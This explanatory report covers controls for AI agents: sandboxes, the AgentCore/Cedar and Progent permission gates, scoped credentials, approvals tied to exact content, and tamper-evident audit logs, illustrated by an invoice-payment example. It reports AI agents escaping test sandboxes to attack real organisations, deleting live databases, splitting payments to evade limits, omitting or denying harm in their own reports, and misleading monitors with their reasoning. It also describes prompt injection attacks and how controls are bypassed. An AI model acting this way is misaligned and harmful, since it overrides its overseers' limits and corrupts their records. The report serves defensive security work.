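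It recommends building on components that attackers have tested for years. That is sensible for a workflow tool, whose developers are unlikely to write a better sandbox than specialists. But the evidence comes from one company's products, and the test Schneier quotes shows that a standard virtual machine can fail too.

### Gaps and sandboxes that never start

Programs often receive passwords and keys through environment variables, which each program inherits from the one that started it. A sandbox that limits only file and network access does not hide these variables. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that an agent able to run commands in a container can read such secrets in any sandbox mode.

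Claude Code can remove environment variables that contain credentials or replace them with placeholders, but only if someone lists them, because it has no default list. Version 2.0 of n8n stops users' code from reading environment variables, which is safer because it doesn't depend on an administrator remembering each secret.

Some process sandboxes do not start because the operating system features they need are missing, which is especially likely inside a container. NVIDIA warns that an agent may then run commands unsandboxed without notice. Claude Code's documentation states that, by default, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed if a required component is missing or the platform is unsupported. A setting makes it stop instead. On Windows, Claude Code has a sandbox only when it runs inside a Linux environment.

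Sandlock does not run on versions of Linux too old to enforce its rules, which is the safer default. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to the sandbox itself. If a tool keeps running without its sandbox, the firm may believe for months that the sandbox is working.

After OpenAI disclosed its July escape, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its own models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six runs, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The tests were supposed to be offline, and the models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open.

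The earliest of these runs dated from April, and nobody noticed until the review in late July. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out, whereas Anthropic's used a connection that was already there, so stronger isolation software would not have helped. Anthropic says that testing every route to the internet before starting and watching the logs as the tests ran could have revealed the problem sooner. A firm can run a similar check by having a harmless program in the sandbox try to read a forbidden file and contact a forbidden address.

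Users also create gaps to get their work done. Some common programs, including the container tool Docker, do not work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Claude Code's documentation suggests excluding the commands that need them, but an excluded command runs with the user's full access. The sandbox also does not cover the agent's file tools, local tool servers or the scripts that run automatically at certain points. To confine everything, the user has to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox program that Anthropic provides.

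### What the task itself has to reach

Even a flawless sandbox cannot protect what it lets the code use. According to gVisor's documentation, an attacker who takes over a program inside the sandbox gets whatever access the program had. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that any permitted network access can leak data the agent can read, and that an agent can alter any project folder it can write to. Replit's agent held working credentials for the live database, so a sandbox that allowed the connection would also have allowed the deletion.

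Wang and Zheng describe the most dangerous combination as private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out, which Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". They point out that a single sandbox cannot separate the three, because a legitimate step often needs all of them. Sandlock lets developers divide a task into stages, each in its own sandbox. The stage that reads strangers' text can run without network access, and a separate stage can use the network without receiving that text.

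In the invoice workflow, one stage could read the supplier's email and pass on only the supplier's number, the amount and the bank account. A second stage, with no access to the email, would request the payment. A hidden instruction in the invoice could then not reach that second stage.

Wang and Zheng acknowledge that their sandboxes limit what each stage can do, but not the content that passes between stages. If the reading stage's output is corrupted and gives the wrong bank account, the payment stage will send a well-formed request, through an approved tool, to the wrong recipient. To stop the payment, something outside the model has to compare the account with the one on file.

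## How does a platform enforce permissions outside the model?

A platform can enforce permissions by putting a policy gate between the agent and its tools. The model can request any action, but it cannot edit the gate's rules or skip the check. The gate can hold an invoice agent to a payment limit even after a hidden instruction has misled the model. However, it cannot detect whether the firm owes a payment that satisfies the rules.

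Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells such a gate as part of AgentCore, its platform for running agents. The gate became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Its rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for defining who may do what.

### From tool call to decision

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore puts security rules in one place, rather than in checks that developers write into each tool. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that checks in each tool are harder to get around than instructions to the model, but scatter the rules across many programs, where they are difficult to review.

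In AgentCore, a payment request from the invoice agent would go through these steps:

1. The agent sends the tool call to AgentCore Gateway, a service that stands in front of the firm's tools, instead of sending it to the payment tool.
2. The gateway identifies the caller from an access token that comes with the request. The firm's login service issues and signs this token, which can also state the caller's role.
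3. The policy engine compares the request with the firm's rules. Each rule names a principal (who is calling), an action (which tool) and a resource (which gateway), and can add conditions on the tool's inputs, such as the amount.
4. If the rules allow the call, the gateway forwards it to the payment tool. Otherwise the tool never receives it, and the agent gets an error message.

The signed token deserves more trust than the inputs, because the model cannot invent or alter the role in the token but writes the amount and the account number itself. The rules therefore have to restrict those two values. In AgentCore the resource is always the gateway, so a rule about a particular bank account must also test the inputs.

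Cedar has two kinds of rule, `permit` and `forbid`. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that the engine allows a request if at least one `permit` rule and no `forbid` rule matches it, and otherwise refuses it. This is default deny, so an engine without any rules refuses everything. The order of the rules makes no difference.

Because prohibitions override permissions, a security team can set a limit that no other team's permission can undo. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes an unconditional `forbid` rule for emergencies that blocks every tool on the gateway, and another rule that blocks a single user whose account may be compromised.

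The gateway also hides any tool that the rules always forbid from the agent's tool list. The rules can still forbid a listed tool for particular inputs, according to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, because the gateway receives the inputs only when the agent makes the call.

### Three payments under one rule

Suppose the firm allows its agent to make payments of up to 500 to listed suppliers. In Cedar, the rule could look like this, with short names in place of AWS's long identifiers:

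```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___request_payment",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"invoice-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "accounts" &&
  ["ACC-1041", "ACC-1077"].contains(context.input.toAccount) &&
  context.input.amount <= 500
};
```

The caller must belong to the accounts department, the receiving account must be on the list, and the amount, a whole number, must not exceed 500. No other rule permits payments. The agent now requests three of them:

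| Requested payment | Account listed? | 500 or less? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 420 to a listed supplier, for the right invoice | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| 900 to a listed supplier | Yes | No | Refuse |
| 420 to a listed supplier, for the wrong invoice | Yes | Yes | Allow |

The gate blocks the payment of 900 only because no rule permits it. The payment may still be legitimate, so the firm needs another way to handle large invoices, such as having a person approve them.

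The gate lets the third payment through even though it is a mistake. Perhaps the agent confused two invoices from the same supplier and is about to pay one that the firm disputes. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a Cedar rule in AgentCore can use the caller's identity and the tool's defined inputs. It has no access to the supplier's email or the reason for the payment. The firm could add an invoice number to the inputs, but this rule could check only that the agent had supplied one.

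Wang and colleagues found a related weakness in their simulated incidents. With allow-lists, spending caps and similar checks in place, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 7 of 144 sessions. When they changed the form of the harmful action so that the check no longer matched it, the model caused harm in 22 of 69 sessions. They wrote these variants for only some of the incidents, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but the other four models also did worse in the variants.

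### Mistakes in the rules

A rule can also differ from what its author meant. AWS's introduction to Cedar describes a refund limit of "$500 or less", but its example rule permits only amounts below 500, so the gate would refuse a refund of exactly $500. This mistake only blocks a legitimate refund, but a similar one in a `forbid` rule could allow a payment that the firm meant to stop.

Cedar makes some mistakes easier to find. The language has no loops and stores nothing between requests, so software can translate a set of rules into logical formulas and prove facts about every possible request. AWS gives several examples of errors that this analysis detects:

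- A rule permits refunds only to customers who are both "Gold" and "Platinum", so it never applies. The author meant "or".
- A rule permits discounts on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, so it always applies.
- A rule permits refunds below 100 to gold customers, but a prohibition on their refunds below 500 cancels it.

The software can also compare two versions of a rule set. In one of AWS's examples, adding a condition to an exception loosens the rules, although it looks like it tightens them. The exception now blocks fewer orders, so the gate would accept a discounted order for 73 limited-edition items that it previously rejected.

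However, the analysis can only find rules that are odd in themselves or that differ from an earlier version. The refund rule with the wrong limit is consistent, so the analysis cannot detect the mistake unless somebody separately states that 500 should be included. The same problem arises when users describe a rule in plain English and have a model translate it into Cedar, an option AgentCore also supports.

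A firm can test its rules before enforcing them. In `LOG_ONLY` mode, the engine records what it would have decided about real requests but doesn't enforce those decisions, according to AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration*. The firm can use this record to find legitimate payments that the rules would block. But if it forgets to switch to enforcement, the engine will keep logging the agent's forbidden actions without stopping them.

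### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so if the agent splits the invoice for 900 into two payments of 450, the gate allows both. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and identifies limits on the combined effect of many actions as one of the field's main gaps.

In the summer of 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can depend on what the agent has already done (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026). The policy engine keeps a history of each session, recording a request when it authorises a call, a response when the tool succeeds, and an error when a rule blocks the call or the tool fails. A rule can then test whether such events occurred within a set period.

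AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* shows a rule that allows a transfer only to an account that the agent has looked up in the past hour. The invoice firm could also require that a recent lookup in its accounting database returned an unpaid invoice with the same number, account and amount. This would stop the agent from paying an invoice twice or paying the wrong sum. The disputed invoice would still get through if the database listed it as unpaid. Rules about earlier actions can check more of a payment's purpose, but only the part that the firm has recorded correctly.

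A rule can also keep a running total. One of AWS's examples refuses transfers once their sum over five minutes reaches 3,000, so the third transfer of 1,000 fails. Such totals are easy to get wrong because agents can make several calls at once. InfoQ describes three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 under a cap of $5,000. If the rule adds up responses, the total is still zero when each request arrives, and all three pass. Changing one word in the rule, so that it adds up requests instead, makes the third transfer fail.

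The history covers only one session. The software that calls the gateway chooses the session's ID, so it can reset the total by starting a new session. AWS warns that a limit on the number of calls therefore won't stop a determined caller. No condition can look back more than 24 hours, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. AgentCore also has rate limits for each user, described in AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, but these restrict requests, connections and model usage, not money. A firm that wants a monthly spending limit should set it in the payment system.

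Cedar's formal analysis also cannot check rules about earlier actions, where mistakes are hardest to spot. AWS made Dogwood a separate language because of this limit on the analysis.

### Progent: rules for each task

An administrator writes AgentCore's rules in advance, and the rules have to suit every task the agent might get. Least privilege would be stricter, allowing only what the current task needs. For example, an agent summarising emails does not need permission to send them, even if other tasks require it.

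*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025; current version May 2026) describes a research system in which a language model writes the rules for each task. Ordinary code enforces those rules much as AgentCore does. The code compares each call's tool name and inputs with the rules, applies prohibitions first, and refuses any call that no rule allows.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The first set of rules allows only a search for that email. The agent finds that the task is to post a summary of recent emails on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes permission to read emails and post messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the rule to allow messages only to that name. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to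 forward it, but the call fails because no rule allows the agent to send email.

The model that updates the rules reads the same emails, so the hidden instruction might persuade it to allow the forwarding. Progent therefore compares the old rules, P, with the proposed ones, P′. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that P allows, an update takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An update to the rules can skip approval only if the new rules allow no call that the old ones refused. A solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can all be true at once, checks this for all possible inputs. Any other update counts as an expansion and needs approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only shrink, even if the model that writes the rules has been fooled. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks, only 6% of updates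 needed approval.

Progent cut the share of prompt injection attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before.

The guarantee about expansions contributed little to these figures, because Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. Most of the protection came from the first set of rules, which the model writes before it reads any outside text. Those rules alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

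In the main tests, both the agent and the rule-writer used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that readily follows injected instructions. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attacks succeeded in 6.8% of cases without Progent and 0.5% with it. The proportional reduction is still large, but a permission check prevents fewer attacks when the model itself resists most of them.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that hostile text could loosen the rules during an update. The check on expansions answers the second objection as long as whoever approves them reviews them carefully. The first objection remains, since most of the attacks that succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those the task needed. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot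 stop harm that stays within the permissions a task requires, such as when an attacker persuades a shopping agent to prefer one valid product over another. The payment for the wrong invoice is the same type of harm, although no attacker was involved.

### Whose permissions should the agent have?

A permission gate has to identify the caller, and a request from an agent involves at least two parties: the agent and the person who gave it the task. Surapani and colleagues stress that a valid credential shows who is making the request, but not whether the person delegated this particular action.

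The simplest arrangement is for the agent to inherit the user's permissions. This prevents it from doing anything the user couldn't, but usually gives it far more access than the task needs. For example, an accounts manager may be able to change suppliers' bank details, but an agent that only processes invoices should not have that permission. The records would also show the agent's actions as the manager's.

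Alternatively, the agent can have its own identity. The firm can then give it fewer permissions than any employee, suspend it without locking anyone out, and tell its actions apart from those of people. The risk is that people can use the agent to do things they aren't permitted to do themselves. If the payment tool checks only the agent's identity, a trainee who may not make payments can ask the agent to make one. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which one agent sends a message to a more privileged agent to get it to act. The paper criticises Progent and similar gates for checking single tool calls and overlooking such exchanges.

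It is better to use both identities. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends passing the agent's identity and the user's with every call, so that the systems behind the tools can apply the user's limits. An action should go ahead only if the user may do it and the agent's role includes it. The trainee's payment then fails because the trainee lacks permission to make it, and the manager's change of bank details fails because the agent's role doesn't include it.

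This does not work when a workflow starts by itself. If a new email triggers the invoice agent, no user has made a request, so the agent has to rely on its own identity. Its permissions then need to be especially narrow, since no user's limits also apply.

### Narrow, short-lived and revocable credentials

The gate allows or blocks each call, but the system behind the tool usually checks only the credential sent with the request. At PocketOS, a token meant for managing web domains was enough to delete the live database.

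A credential should therefore work only for the actions the task requires. It should also expire soon, to limit how long a stolen or forgotten copy is useful. The firm should be able to revoke it at once, without changing a password that other programs depend on. In AgentCore, the platform can store the credentials for each tool and attach them to the agent's outgoing requests, so the agent never needs to hold the payment system's password.

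Permissions can still outlast the step that required them. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a gate for coding agents that withdraws a permission when its subtask ends. In one example, an agent must carry a setting over from one program file to another. It starts with access to the first file and its test. PORTICO grants access to the second file when the agent reaches that part of the work, and removes that access when the tests pass. A rule written beforehand must cover the request; the agent's own statement that it needs a file is never enough. The permission must also end with an event that the agent cannot fake.

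Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the tasks equally well. PORTICO refused all 10 attempts to use a permission after its subtask had ended, while the other system allowed all 10. The test is small and does not measure how often agents reuse old permissions in practice, but it suggests that a platform can withdraw permissions without hurting task performance.

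The invoice agent's permission to pay a particular invoice could end as soon as the payment system confirms the transfer. AWS instead recommends that firms review permissions every quarter and remove unused ones. These reviews catch permissions left over from old workflows, but an agent could take many actions with those permissions in the three months between reviews.

### Tying an approval to its exact content

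The firm might let a person approve the payment of 900. The approval protects the firm only if it applies to that payment alone. If the software records only that the person has approved the payment tool, the agent can later use the tool to pay a different account or amount.

Wang and colleagues tested this with a simulated tool whose description changed after the user had approved it. When the approval was tied to the tool's name, the agent caused harm in 15 of 16 sessions. When it was tied to a hash of the description, the agent caused harm in none of 16. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and practically any change to the text produces a different code. The software checked the hash at every call, so the old approval no longer applied once the description had changed.

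A matching hash shows only that the tool's description hasn't changed. It offers no protection if the tool was already harmful when the user approved it, or if the provider later changes how the tool works without changing the description. This is a serious gap because malicious or altered components were the leading cause of harm in the simulations. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 19 of 39 sessions with such components.

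An approval for a payment should likewise specify the account, the amount and the invoice. A similar AWS rule allows a share sale only if someone approved the same number of the same shares within the past hour. Another AWS rule limits each approval to one completed transfer. With both rules, approval for the 900 invoice would not cover a payment of 950 or a second payment of 900. The person also has to see these details before agreeing, because otherwise they haven't knowingly approved what the software then allows.

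### Calls that avoid the gate

AgentCore's rules apply only to tool traffic that goes through the gateway. If the invoice agent can run code with internet access and finds a password for the payment system, its code can contact that system directly, and the limit of 500 has no effect. PocketOS's agent reached Railway in much the same way.

Besides tools, tool servers can offer agents documents and ready-made prompts, and AWS states that the gateway always lets these through. A document with a hidden instruction can therefore still reach the model, and the gateway can only refuse the resulting tool calls. Rules about earlier actions also do not cover requests that cross from one AWS account or region to another.

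Progent can run as a separate program between the agent and its tools, which requires no changes to the agent. In that form, it cannot control tools built into the agent. Developers can control these tools too by adding Progent to the agent's code, but users of a finished product often cannot do that.

To keep the agent from bypassing the gate, the firm needs a sandbox that blocks every network route from the agent's code except the one to the gateway. The payment system should also require a credential that the gateway holds, so that it rejects any request the agent sends by another route.

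## What should an audit log record, and what can it show?

If the invoice agent makes a payment it should not have made, the firm needs to find out what the agent did and on whose authority. An audit log can show both if software outside the agent writes it, each record holds the necessary fields, and nobody can alter it unnoticed. Even then, the log shows only the actions that the software recorded, and a mistaken payment that the rules allowed looks like any other.

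### What each record should contain

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) bases its requirements for agent logs on five questions an investigator has to answer after an agent causes harm: what happened, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted.

Suppose the firm has left its policy gate in the mode that logs decisions without enforcing them, and the agent pays an invoice for 900 although its limit is 500. The table shows a useful record of that payment. Its fields follow the lists in Surapani and colleagues and in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026).

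| Field | Example | What the firm learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Accounts manager | On whose behalf the agent acted |
| Agent | Invoice agent, version 12 | Which program to fix |
| Task | Process invoice 318 | Whether the payment belonged to the job |
| Tool and inputs | Payment tool: 900 to ACC-1041 | What exactly the agent requested |
| Permission decision | Would refuse, over 500; logging only | Which rule applied, and whether the gate enforced it |
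| Result | Transfer confirmed | Whether the money left the account |
| Time | 10:03:12 | What came before and after |
| Chain of delegation | Manager, then invoice agent, then payment agent | Who passed the task to whom |

Nian and colleagues point out that if a rule depends on information the log doesn't store, no number of other records can show whether the agent obeyed it. For example, a log that omits payment amounts could list every payment the agent made and still not show which ones exceeded 500.

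The log should also record the calls that the gate refused. Suppose the gate refuses a payment of 900 and the agent then makes two payments of 450. If the log records only completed payments, a reviewer will see two ordinary transfers and miss that the agent got around its limit.

Records of approvals need careful interpretation. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the agent's log shows that the user confirmed something in the chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and attachment. If the server's log is complete, this one email disproves the firm's claim. The chat confirmation shows only that somebody using that account confirmed something, and even a recorded approval for that recipient and attachment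 would not show what the person understood.

Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace AI agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. When an agent uses a valid credential, its action looks legitimate even if nobody can tell whose request led to it.

Experts disagree about whether to store the model's written reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log it, including the plans the agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues record only the action the model proposed, because the reasoning varies in form between models, may contain private data, and may be something that some providers' contracts forbid storing. Reasoning can help an investigator work out why an agent acted, but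 it is weak evidence of what the agent did.

Separate fields also make a log much easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this on artificial data by searching for particular decisions by safety rules. Every result of a search by field was relevant, compared with about 1 in 77 results of a plain text search.

### Why the agent should not write the log

Agents often misreport what they have done. In incidents that Wang and colleagues simulated, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna.

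These omissions need not be deliberate, since an agent cannot report a problem it has not noticed. Another model read 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the agent had received output that showed the hazard before it acted, but its own text never named the hazard.

A model's reasoning can mislead investigators too. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had apparently attacked real organisations because they believed they were in a simulation, a belief that often appeared in their reasoning. Anthropic later re-ran parts of the sessions with different evidence. When Anthropic made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that the systems might be real, the model mostly carried on. Anthropic now describes the reasoning as biased and says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from the model's statements.

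The platform should therefore write the log from the tool calls it handles and the results it receives. But the harness, the software around the model, can also omit or invent records if it is faulty or an attacker controls it. *Hearsay* (2026) addresses this with a second log. The harness has to call the model to get anything done, so a separate process records every request to the model and every reply. Software then compares the two logs. An entry found only in the second log means the harness omitted it, and an entry found only in the harness's log means the harness invented or rewrote it.

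Zhao and colleagues report a test with 28 planted omissions and inventions. Tamper protection on the harness's own log flagged none of them, while comparing that log with the outside log flagged all 28. The test shows that the comparison works, but not how often real harnesses falsify their records.

The second log consists largely of the agent's words, so it can prove that the agent reported a payment but not that the bank made one. The invoice firm should also compare its log with the bank statement to find transfers that bypassed the log, as well as logged payments that failed or never happened.

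### How a hash chain reveals an edit

Whoever causes harm may try to remove the evidence from the log. Pirch and colleagues tried to alter the log files of four open-source agents. They succeeded with OpenClaw and with IronClaw and NemoClaw, which are both designed with security in mind, but not with Nanobot. Most such agents keep their logs in ordinary files that a malicious tool can overwrite. Pirch and colleagues recommend letting only the harness write to the log, and using storage that accepts new records but prevents changes to old ones, or at least reveals any change.

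A hash chain reveals changes by linking each record to the one before it. The platform calculates a hash, the short code that changes with practically any change to a text, from the new record and the previous hash together:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

H is the hash function, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every record up to that point. The table applies this to three records from the invoice workflow, using invented four-character codes in place of real hashes, which are much longer. In this example, somebody later changes the second record to show an approval that nobody gave.

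| Record | Original content | Original hash | Hash recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent looked up invoice 318: 900 due to ACC-1041 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent requested payment of 900; gate would refuse, logging only | b240 | 51fa |
| 3 | Payment system confirmed the transfer | e98d | 0a67 |

An auditor recalculates the hashes from the start. The first one matches, but the edited second record gives 51fa where the log lists b240, so the auditor knows something has changed. If the editor also replaces b240 with 51fa, the mismatch moves to the third record, because its hash now comes out as 0a67 instead of e98d.

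An editor who controls the whole log can replace that hash as well, which makes the chain consistent and lets the forged approval pass the check. The only remaining evidence is a copy of e98d kept where the editor cannot reach it. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a log for AI systems that design DNA, acknowledges this limit in its own software. While one administrator controls both the log and the checking program, the chain detects accidental changes and edits by people with restricted access, but not a rewrite by that administrator. Removing the newest records leaves a shorter chain that is still valid, so the software can also compare the log with a record count stored elsewhere.

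Where the latest hash should go depends on who might dispute the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues think storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for a firm's internal audits. Two companies that already trust the same auditor or timestamping service can use that auditor or service. They recommend a public blockchain only when the parties have not agreed on a neutral third party. In their test, publishing one hash to a public blockchain for every 100 records cost $2.30 per 100,000 records. The invoice firm could send the latest hash to its outside accountant every hour.

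The interval between saved hashes matters because an attacker who takes over the server can rewrite everything logged since the last one. The attacker can also make the server log false records from then on, with valid hashes. A hash chain protects only the records covered by a hash saved before the break-in, so it cannot replace restrictions on who may write to the log.

The chain adds too little delay to justify leaving it out. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system added a median of 48 microseconds per record. Nian and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds to check an action before it ran and write a tamper-evident record, while a call to a model usually takes half a second or more.

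### Records that go missing

A log can lose records even without an attacker. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a system with a policy gate and a shared log. The log was complete when actions ran one at a time, but it lost 9.66% of records when two processes wrote to it at once, 21.93% with four processes and 31.32% with eight. No error message reported the missing records.

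Jing fixed the fault by making the processes take turns and wait until each record was safely on disk. No records were lost in any of the repeated tests, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. Without this fix, a firm that runs one invoice agent may never see the fault, but one that runs several at the end of the month could lose a large part of its log when it makes the most payments.

Jing's software also silently skipped damaged lines when it read the log, so an investigator could have mistaken an incomplete log for a complete one. The software needed a separate check to count those lines. A hash chain reveals a missing record only if the record was added to the chain before it disappeared. If the gate numbers each call before anything else happens, a missing number shows that a record is missing.

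Large logs can also slow the agent down. Jing's gate searched the log to confirm that an approval was genuine and unused. With 50,000 lines, finding a recent record took 164 milliseconds. Searching from the end cut this to under one millisecond, although finding the oldest record still took 228 milliseconds.

The firm also has to decide what the agent may do when the log is unavailable. In Jing's tests, the correct response is to refuse the action. That makes sense for payments, because a late payment is easier to fix than one nobody can trace. The firm might accept a gap in the log when the agent is reading an invoice.

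### The privacy cost

A more detailed log is more useful to investigators, but also to anyone who steals it. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log may contain the user's full request, personal data the agent retrieved, and details of the agent's credentials. In the invoice workflow, the log would hold suppliers' names, bank details and correspondence in one place, perhaps for years, since some laws require firms to keep logs. An employee without permission to open the mailbox could read the same emails in the log.

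The firm can reduce this risk by recording less. To investigate a payment, it needs the account, the amount and the invoice number, but rarely the whole email. It should remove passwords and tokens before writing the record, and limit who can read the log and how long it keeps the contents.

Bindschaedler and colleagues store each record's contents outside the chain, encrypted with a separate key. The chain holds a hash of the contents and a few basic details, such as the tool's name and the time. An auditor investigating three payments out of a thousand gets three keys. The chain stays intact when the firm deletes old contents. However, the per-record keys come from a key for the whole batch, so a court that obtains the batch key can open every record in the batch.

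### What a complete log does not reveal

A harmful action looks normal in the log if the agent had permission to take it. Anthropic notes that when hidden text in a tool's output leads an agent to leak data, the log "just shows a successful, authorized API call". Anthropic therefore inspects tool output before the model reads it, although this slows the agent and misses some attacks.

A log that also records which documents the agent read lets an investigator trace the cause of an action. If a supplier complains about a payment, the firm can find the email the agent read just before making it. But somebody has to suspect the payment first, because nothing in the log marks it as unusual.

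Isolating an agent can hide its activity from the people responsible for monitoring it. Claude Cowork's virtual machine, for example, hid activity from firms' security software. A platform that isolates an agent this way has to produce its own records from inside the virtual machine, because the firm's existing tools can't.

Investigators may overlook relevant records. Anthropic's July 2026 review of about 141,000 test sessions missed a set of sessions that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside research organisation. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems.

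Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

In *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, Raftari (2026) concludes that a clean audit is weak evidence unless the organisation can show that the records were complete and that its search would have found a problem. An organisation can test its search by planting a few known violations in a copy of the log and checking whether the search finds them.

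Firms increasingly use AI models for such searches because no person could read so many records. What these models read can mislead them. Anthropic tested monitors that examine an agent's reasoning after a session has ended, and they missed the incident with Claude Mythos 5 because they accepted its reasoning that the systems were simulated and no real harm was occurring. Logs can also contain hidden instructions from the original attack. When Anthropic's staff posted the prompt from their phishing exercise in an internal Slack channel, a colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff added a marker to the thread to detect whether an agent picked it up.

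### Recording, monitoring and prevention

An audit log lets a firm investigate an action after it has happened. Live monitoring examines actions as they happen and raises an alarm, which helps only if someone responds in time or the monitor can stop the agent automatically.

According to Raftari's reconstruction, OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious network activity on 27 June 2026, but the company did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 10 and 13 July. The company noticed further suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day.

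Monitors that can block an action avoid that delay. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its own incidents. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew what the monitors had to find. They may miss new kinds of bad behaviour, as may any control that depends on recognising it.

A payment can go through in seconds, so an alert to the accounts manager would probably arrive too late. The gate has to refuse the payment of 900 before the payment system receives it. The gate is also a good place to write the log, because it handles every call sent through it and can record which rule it applied. It should record each request before forwarding it and add the result afterwards. If the system crashes in between, the firm still has a record that the agent tried to pay and can ask the bank whether the money left.

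## How much harm do the controls prevent in tests?

In tests from 2026, controls outside the model stopped most harmful actions, and a policy gate worked much better with a sandbox than alone. Protection weakened when researchers adapted the test to the control. Most of this evidence comes from three studies that counted different things. Their results show what a control added within one experiment, but they don't establish how much harm it prevents in general.

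### A gate and a sandbox, added in steps

Jing wrote 313 test cases for an agent that runs commands on a Windows computer. Of these, 54 are harmless tasks, 74 are openly dangerous operations, such as deleting protected files, and 122 are dangerous operations disguised to get past a filter. Another 31 misuse an approval, for example by changing a file after someone has approved it. In the remaining 32, Jing broke part of the system to see whether it would refuse to act.

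Jing ran the cases through eight versions of the system, five of which are directly comparable. The table includes only 117 of the 122 disguised operations because the other five would fail on any computer.

| Version | Disguised operations let through (of 117) | Harmless tasks refused (of 54) |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 115 (98.3%) | 0 |
| Simple gate that checks a command's text | 51 (43.6%) | 0 |
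| Full gate | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| Full gate that also rechecks approved files | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| The same with an operating-system sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 6 (11.1%) |

The full gate adds several features to the simple one, including a fixed format for requests and an audit log. Jing added these features together, so the results do not show which of them cut the number from 51 to 36. Rechecking approved files made no difference to the disguised operations, but with it the system blocked 90.3% of misused approvals, up from 61.3%.

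The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 operations that the gate had let through. A gate that reads commands has to recognise a dangerous one in any form, whereas a sandbox only has to protect the file that the command would change.

All six refusals of harmless tasks came from the sandbox. Jing traces them to a mismatch between the two controls' lists of allowed folders. The gate allowed work in the computer's temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed changes only in the agent's working folder. A vendor could probably avoid some of these refusals by giving both controls the same list.

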